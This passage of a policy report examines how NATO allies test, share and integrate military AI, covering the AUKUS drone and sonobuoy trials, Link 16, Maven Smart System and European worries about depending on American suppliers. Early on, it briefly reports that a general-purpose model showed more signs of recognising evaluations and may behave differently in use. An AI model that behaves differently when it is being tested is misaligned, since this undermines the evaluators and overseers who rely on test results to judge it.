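B should also not assume that A's testing was thorough, even for A's own purposes. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations of American military systems. One reason for the shortfalls was that the tested systems differed from those the forces would receive. DOT&E also often approved test plans with conditions, commonly because the plans covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical climates. These figures cover military systems in general rather than AI, but they suggest that the desert-and-snow problem is fairly ordinary, though learned models make it harder to estimate.

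Allies could save a lot of work by recognising each other's test results. If one ally has documented its desert test well, another can skip that test and spend its money on testing in snow. But the best-established precedent is for the buyer to retest equipment itself. Under its Foreign Comparative Testing programme, the United States tests foreign equipment that it might buy, and 280 projects over 40 years led to purchases.

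General-purpose models add another difficulty because some now show signs of recognizing tests and may behave differently in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

### Trials among the closest allies

The most advanced joint trials of AI have taken place in small groups outside NATO. In November 2018, Australia hosted Autonomous Warrior, an exercise with 450 personnel from the Five Eyes countries. More than 100 engineers worked on and tested Allied Impact, a command-and-control system that combined software from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The system was meant to let one operator control 17 different unmanned systems, and included a component that recommended actions. The trial showed that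 four countries could assemble such a system and test it in the field. Stanley-Lockman, who describes the trial, does not report how well a single operator controlled all 17.

Since 2023, most of the public evidence has come from AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its second pillar covers advanced technology, including AI. The first AI trial, held on Salisbury Plain in England in April 2023, involved more than 70 people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) describes how the three countries developed machine-learning models together and flew them on different national drones, including a British Blue Bear Ghost and an Australian CT220. The drones had to detect and track military targets. Vehicles at the trial included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a hired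 self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

During the trial, the teams retrained models while the drones were in flight, added new targets and passed the updated models to the other countries. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) confirms that the partners exchanged models and used them on each other's drones. This is probably the clearest public case of allies using one country's AI in another country's equipment, as NATO standards are supposed to let them do with fuel and ammunition.

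The British release gives little basis for judging how well this worked. It omits the detection rate, the number of false alarms and how long the retraining took. It mentions joint test and evaluation processes, but not the checks a retrained model had to pass before it went to another country's drone. In-flight retraining is useful when an enemy brings out an unfamiliar vehicle, but it produces a new version of the model with almost no test record. The partners would have to test that version very quickly or trust it largely untested.

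The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023 that tested whether autonomous vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected in a contested environment, where an enemy interferes. According to Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities in the vehicles and their sensors. Governments have good reason to keep the results of such exercises secret.

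In February and March 2024, the AUKUS partners flew several drones from each country in the same airspace during Project Convergence, a large experiment led by the US Army. A joint team on the ground retrained models and sent them to the aircraft. Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that allow a human operator to "locate, disable and destroy" targets on the ground. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the models detected targets for simulated strikes. The Australian account is the safer guide to what happened, because the British one seems to describe what the technology is for.

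The trials may help with the problem of desert and snow. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the partners were no longer training systems solely on American operational data. More varied data should make a model less dependent on one country's conditions, but no official account compares a model trained on all three countries' data with one trained on American data alone.

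Results have lagged behind promises. According to Dstl, the three defence ministers announced in December 2023 that they intended to integrate the technology into national programmes in 2024. In August 2024, Dstl still wrote that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven".

AI for submarine hunting has come closer to ordinary military use. In December 2023, Dstl (2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In July 2025, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft during an exercise. The algorithms analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let the forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it gives no times or error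 rates.

The same Australian account lists further steps. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems off Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. In March 2026, the three countries exchanged mission and sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain.

All of this information comes from governments reporting on their own projects, and they have little reason to publicize failures. The trials are good evidence that close allies can exchange models, data and control of each other's machines, but poor evidence of how accurate the models are. The three countries involved also trust each other to an unusual degree, and repeating the trials among NATO's 32 members would take far more work.

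### NATO's exercises and their data

NATO's own events are larger and mostly deal with an earlier stage of the work. In September 2019, 800 personnel took part in a maritime exercise with dozens of unmanned systems, meant to make allied systems and procedures work together. NATO also runs the annual Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies and partners connect experimental and nearly finished command-and-control systems to check whether they follow the agreed specifications. This is closer to a test than most exercises are, because correct data exchange is a pass-or-fail result. It would not normally reveal that a detector fails in snow, since systems can exchange a false report correctly.

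The specifications come partly from TIDE Sprint, a NATO forum on digital interoperability. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the May 2026 meeting in Istanbul drew more than 600 participants, and AI was one of its two main streams for the first time. Participants discussed data governance, responsible use and methods for validating AI. The meeting shows that NATO is giving AI more attention, but the organizers described the results as input for later work, and the meeting did not demonstrate that any allied AI systems work together.

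NATO has trouble learning from its exercises because the data they produce has no common format. Deni and colleagues found in 2025 that the alliance could not fully measure how interoperable its forces are, despite collecting large amounts of data. Analysts struggle to compare exercises or countries, and spend time on custom data collection that they could have spent fixing problems. NATO's database of lessons learned has several hundred entries tagged for interoperability, but no structured way to extract the observations. Contributors also tend to report what went wrong, so the database has less information about what works.

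Some members have built their own assessment tools. In the US Army's tool, trained observers answer set questions about areas such as intelligence or command and control, and a spreadsheet turns the answers into scores. The British Army developed a similar tool from related questions, but stopped for lack of resources. Deni and colleagues concluded that NATO might have to create its own standards and tools from scratch. At TIDE Sprint, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) introduced a framework for evaluating data from events and exercises, which NCIA (2026) presents as a source of "structured insights". The framework addresses the right problem, but so far NCIA has only described what it will do.

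This complicates Stanley-Lockman's proposal that allies reuse data from exercises, training and operations to develop and test AI. Exercises do have an advantage here, because organizers can know where every vehicle was at every moment and so can check a model's answers without paying people to label thousands of images. Stanley-Lockman also hoped the data would reveal unexpected behaviour when several autonomous systems operate together, but she left open whether anyone was structuring and storing the data for later use.

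The finding by Deni and colleagues does not settle that question, because they were mainly concerned with assessments of how well forces work together, whereas an AI developer would want sensor recordings. Those may be easier to share in one way, because NATO already has standards for imagery formats. But to use an image in a test, an ally also needs the vehicle's true position, the time, the weather, the sensor settings and the version of any software running. If each country records these differently or not at all, allies may be able to open the images but not use them to compare models.

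Relying too heavily on exercises is also a risk. They often use the same training areas, most of the vehicles are allied ones, and safety rules limit what forces can do. A model could score well on ten years of exercise recordings and still fail against an enemy that hides its vehicles better.

The proposal is therefore more promising for future exercises than for NATO's archives. Before the next exercise, a small group could agree on a short list of things to record, put position trackers on the vehicles and plan to withhold some of the images from developers for testing. Adding this information afterwards takes much more work because someone has to reconstruct where each vehicle was, which is impossible for many old recordings.

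## AI and data systems in service

In daily operations, allied forces can exchange data in two main ways. They can agree on a message standard, so that each country keeps its own systems and translates what it wants to share into a common format. Or they can connect to a shared platform, which takes in data in many formats and shows every user the same picture. NATO has long relied on a message standard, Link 16. Since 2025 it has also had a platform, the American command-and-control system Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help staff gather information and direct forces.

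### How Link 16 works

Link 16 is a jam-resistant radio network for aircraft, ships and ground units, and STANAG 5516 defines its messages. The units take turns transmitting in short time slots. For an air defence radar, the process works roughly like this:

1. The radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. Each sufficiently strong echo becomes a "plot", a point with a distance, a direction and a time.
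2. The unit's own computer compares plots from successive sweeps. If several fit the path of one moving object, it opens a "track" with a position, speed and heading. It discards the plots it cannot match as clutter, which may come from waves, birds or hillsides.
3. The crew or the software identifies the track, for instance as a friendly aircraft.
4. The unit transmits the track as a standard message, and the other units display it.

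This takes little radio capacity, and a crew can use a track without knowing what kind of radar produced it. But in the second step, units throw away echoes that could have revealed a target if someone had combined them with data from other sensors, according to *NATO’s digital arsenal*, a 2026 article from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

In a hypothetical example, three radars cover the same patch of sky. A small drone gives each radar a usable echo on 30 percent of sweeps, and clutter gives each a false echo on 2 percent. A computer opens a track if it has echoes from at least three sweeps out of five.

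| Over five sweeps (invented numbers) | Chance of tracking the drone | Chance of a false track |
|---|---|---|
| One radar alone | 16% | 0.008% |
| Three radars sharing only tracks | 41% | 0.023% |
| Three radars pooling their plots | 78% | 0.19% |

If the radars share only tracks, at least one of them has to find the drone by itself, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.84³, or 41 percent. If they pool their plots, a sweep counts as a success when any of the three gets an echo. This happens on 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, of sweeps, which makes three successes out of five likely. Pooling almost doubles the chance of tracking the drone, but it also makes false tracks eight times as common. The example assumes that the radars' errors are independent and that the computer can align their positions precisely.

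### Pooling data from many sensors

The US Navy has built a system that pools radar measurements from ships and aircraft. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes how they share measurements of a target once one of them has at least a tentative track. If one ship's radar loses the target, the others keep the track going. A ship can even hit a target that its own radars never detected. The engineers also found that a rate of false tracks one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they had to add further processing.

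The system was demanding. Each processing unit contained 30 microprocessors, the data link had to outperform ordinary tactical links by several orders of magnitude, and engineers wrote custom software for each type of ship. Even so, the Navy's operational testers found the shipboard version effective and suitable in 2001, according to Grant (2002) in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*. Grant, who had managed the programme at the laboratory, also cites modelling in which radars left out of the network made the joint air picture less clear and consistent. In a coalition, an ally outside such a network could therefore make the picture worse for everyone.

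This history complicates ECFR's explanation for the limits of Link 16. ECFR says that Link 16 was developed in the 1990s and that raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the time, but development began about two decades earlier. According to GAO's *Military Communications* (1992), the Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of developing the original terminals in 1975 and approved limited production in 1989. Armada International's *Let's Get Linky!* also dates the start of development to the 1970s. The earlier date helps ECFR's argument, because computers were even weaker then. But the Navy first tried its pooling system at sea in 1990, so the computers of that decade could handle the measurements of a group of ships if someone paid for the hardware and a much faster link.

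Agreeing on a message format did not get the necessary radio terminals into aircraft. GAO found that in a 1990 test, none of the platforms carrying the new terminals completed a full mission without a critical software failure. The US Air Force dropped its plan to fit them to F-15 fighters in 1991, citing cost, reliability and the lack of a requirement. A senior Pentagon official warned that front-line fighters without the terminals might end up in a support role in multinational wars because they could not exchange data with allied aircraft.

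According to ECFR, Ukraine's Delta system combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from every branch of the armed forces, whoever made the equipment. Data centres then search the combined data for patterns that no single sensor operator could find. Ukrainian forces use the results to direct artillery and drone strikes, run air defence and evacuate the wounded. Elsewhere in Europe, even branches of the same country's forces may use systems that barely work together.

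ECFR thinks analysts credit particular drones with too much of Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026 and Delta with too little. That may be right, but the article gives no figures, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the drones that supply its data. Ukraine is also one country at war, and its government can put all its forces on one architecture, while NATO can't order 32 governments to do the same. And a system that depends on data centres and high-capacity links gives an enemy more to attack than a network that sends short messages between radios.

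### Maven Smart System

NATO bought its AI platform, Maven, from the American company Palantir. The two sides finalized the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), for the command that runs NATO's military operations. American regional commands around the world already used Maven heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), and NATO did not disclose the value of the contract. A representative of NATO's operational headquarters told the defence publication Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from a single source, that the purchase took six months, and that nine NATO nations already used Maven.

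The most detailed account of its progress is SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, which relies on interviews with two US Army officers who lead NATO's Task Force Maven and with a Palantir employee. In June 2026, the task force announced that the system had reached full operational capability and received full security accreditation on classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, the director, said the system had more than 10,000 users. His team had eight people and planned to double in size.

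The number of users is a poor measure of how many national radars, drones and headquarters supply data to the system. David said the priority for the coming months was to connect all systems across the alliance, so this work was evidently unfinished.

Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, said that the task force reaches milestones in days or weeks instead of years, while still pursuing STANAGs. He did not specify which milestones or STANAGs. He contrasted this pace with that of federated mission networking, an effort, prompted by interoperability problems in Afghanistan, to connect national networks. In his view, that effort has made slow and difficult progress over a decade.

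Independent evidence is scarce. *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a RUSI analyst who called buying such a system in six months "insane by defence standards". The analyst added that military software is usually out of date by the time forces have bought, certified and deployed it. This supports the claim that NATO bought Maven quickly, but it doesn't show that allied units now exchange data faster or more accurately, and there appears to be no published outside test of that. Link 16 took 14 years to get from the start of terminal development to limited production, but the comparison makes Maven look better than it should, because NATO was installing an existing product on servers and did not have to fit new radios into fighter aircraft.

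Maven seems to be ahead of the written standards, but it has not replaced them. Allied governments still own most of the sensors and weapons, so the platform has to read whatever formats that equipment produces. Similarly, the US Navy's pooling system could also send its tracks over Link 16.

Replacement is possible, though. The task force wants to offer the rest of the alliance its "ontology", a common scheme for the objects in the data and the relationships between them, so that a tank would be the same kind of entry in a Dutch database as in a Polish one. If enough allies built their systems around it, it would be a standard in practice, although no government had ratified it or entered reservations as many did for 155 mm ammunition. NATO would at least know which allies were connected, which it often cannot tell from national reports on STANAGs. But allies would lose the formal say over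 changes that ratification gives them. A working group could restore that say by turning the scheme into a STANAG, if Palantir let NATO publish enough detail for a competitor to build compatible software.

Lubecke also described a way to enforce national restrictions. If a country supplies a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the image's metadata can keep it out of Maven's targeting functions and so prevent accidental use there. The tag is similar to the machine-readable authority thresholds that Oktenli proposes but more limited, since it controls where an image appears and does not affect when a weapon may fire. An analyst could still see a target in the image and look for it by other means. If the image moves to a national system, the tag works only if that system supports it, so the allies would again need a common standard.

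### Limits on data sharing

Even a good platform can combine only the data that governments allow into it. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) describes the data strategy that NATO adopted in May 2025, which aims to make it a "data-centric organisation". A year later, Major General Paul Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who called for documentation standards for AI models, said that commercial satellite data still reached the alliance mostly "through exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways". Breaking Defense reported that he wanted agreement soon on common policies and data standards. The obstacles he listed included 32 national classification systems, as well as contracts that predate most of the technology. Some allies already use AI to process imagery, while others are still considering basic questions about its use.

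Lynch also wanted allies to agree on how confident a model must be before a commander can use its output. This is harder than choosing a number, because two national models might each assign 80 percent confidence to identifying a missile launcher in an image when one is right in eight such cases out of ten and the other in only six. A shared platform can show the two results side by side, but the confidence figures are comparable only if both countries test their models against known answers.

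In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, reportedly made a similar complaint about secrecy. According to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), he said that outdated security policies hinder NATO's use of AI by limiting allies' ability to share classified information. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicizing NATO's difficulties, paraphrases remarks it attributes to another publication, Rapporteur, without quoting Vandier. The claim is plausible because it fits what Lynch said in public, but the article adds little independent evidence.

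Bilateral agreements, such as the data exchange annexes that Stanley-Lockman recommended, can settle some of these questions for two governments at a time. Covering every pair of NATO's 32 members would take 496 agreements. A common rule would be much less work for data that many allies need, if the allies could agree on one.

### Who controls the shared software

At their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, allied leaders said in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) that they were developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. The declaration does not say who will run this cloud, what standards it will follow, when it will be ready or whether the allies will build it on American software. NATO (2026) does not list the cloud among the key announcements on its summit page.

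The main argument for adopting Maven is that it already exists. American commands use it worldwide, NATO has accredited it for classified networks, and allies that adopt it would share a system with the US forces they expect to fight beside. A senior NATO commander told Politico that there was no real European alternative, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. An alliance that waited for one would meanwhile have to use the fragmented systems that ECFR itself criticizes.

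Supporters also deny that NATO gives up control. David told SIGNAL Media that the alliance has "full sovereignty" over its Maven system because it owns the data, runs the software on its own servers and controls updates. Palantir's Fiona Bradley said that NATO owns the software as well. These would be substantial protections, but deciding which updates to install is different from being able to write them. If the alliance lost its supplier, it might keep an old version running without being able to fix it.

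ECFR worries about this kind of dependence. Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, new American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. In principle it is open source and works with any hardware, so a military could add a new sensor or algorithm to a drone it already owns. But ECFR says the US Air Force manages integration, updates and distribution, and European manufacturers cannot see substantial parts of the code. If so, a European government could not fully check or freely adapt the software on its own drones. The evidence on undisclosed code comes from interviews with developers at two European drone manufacturers, who may have commercial reasons to dislike an American standard.

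American export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also cover elements of the architecture, so European firms that build drones around it could need Washington's permission to export them. ECFR cites a stronger precedent. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine at first could not use them against targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data fell under ITAR, so the United States had to approve such strikes. Storing data on NATO's servers would not remove such a restriction.

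ECFR proposes letting every participating government see the source code and having an independent multinational authority certify, manage and distribute it. ECFR compares this to Linux, the open-source operating system that many companies adapt but none controls. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine to build their own architecture. It says this would be expensive but gives no estimate.

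Access to a system's code would let governments look for hidden restrictions, data leaks and ways to disable the system remotely. It would help much less with AI models, which each ally would still have to test in its own conditions. A multinational authority would also have to approve urgent fixes quickly, which would be difficult under NATO's usual way of making decisions, in which any ally can object. Each government with access to the code would be another place from which an adversary could steal it.

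As a first step towards an alternative, France and Germany have agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone", starting with Arcadia, a French command-and-control platform, and unspecified German counterparts. According to The Next Web, both countries' domestic intelligence services have chosen the French company ChapsVision over Palantir, and the German armed forces have excluded Palantir from their cloud procurement. These decisions show that European governments will turn down an American supplier, but the backbone is still far from entering service.

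Dependence extends to the AI models themselves. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported just before the Ankara summit that Washington decides which allies can use the American models with the strongest cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In November, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). This access is useful to NATO, but it also gives the alliance another American supplier to rely on. Dependence on American suppliers came up that month at NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir. *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (The News International, 2026) gives the example of SpaceX's satellite networks, on which Ukraine relies for battlefield communications.

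The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, also sees a political risk. In a brief from 24 November, ICDS (2026) argues that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles the allies share. But the second Trump administration has put speed first and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States, and should build an entire European AI ecosystem. This is a much larger undertaking than ECFR's open architecture, since a government could inspect all of its command software and still depend on an American model running inside it.

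Suppliers are not parties to STANAGs, so a government that ratifies one cannot guarantee that a company will provide its model on terms the military accepts. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

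A separate European architecture would reduce dependence on Washington but create a new interoperability problem. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the greatest danger is unmanaged divergence between NATO and the EU, more than the fact that their approaches differ. If American forces used Maven and some Europeans used a successor to Arcadia, the two platforms would need an agreed way to exchange sensor data, model outputs and national restrictions. Link 16 could carry finished tracks between them, but the allies would have to write a new standard for much of the rest.
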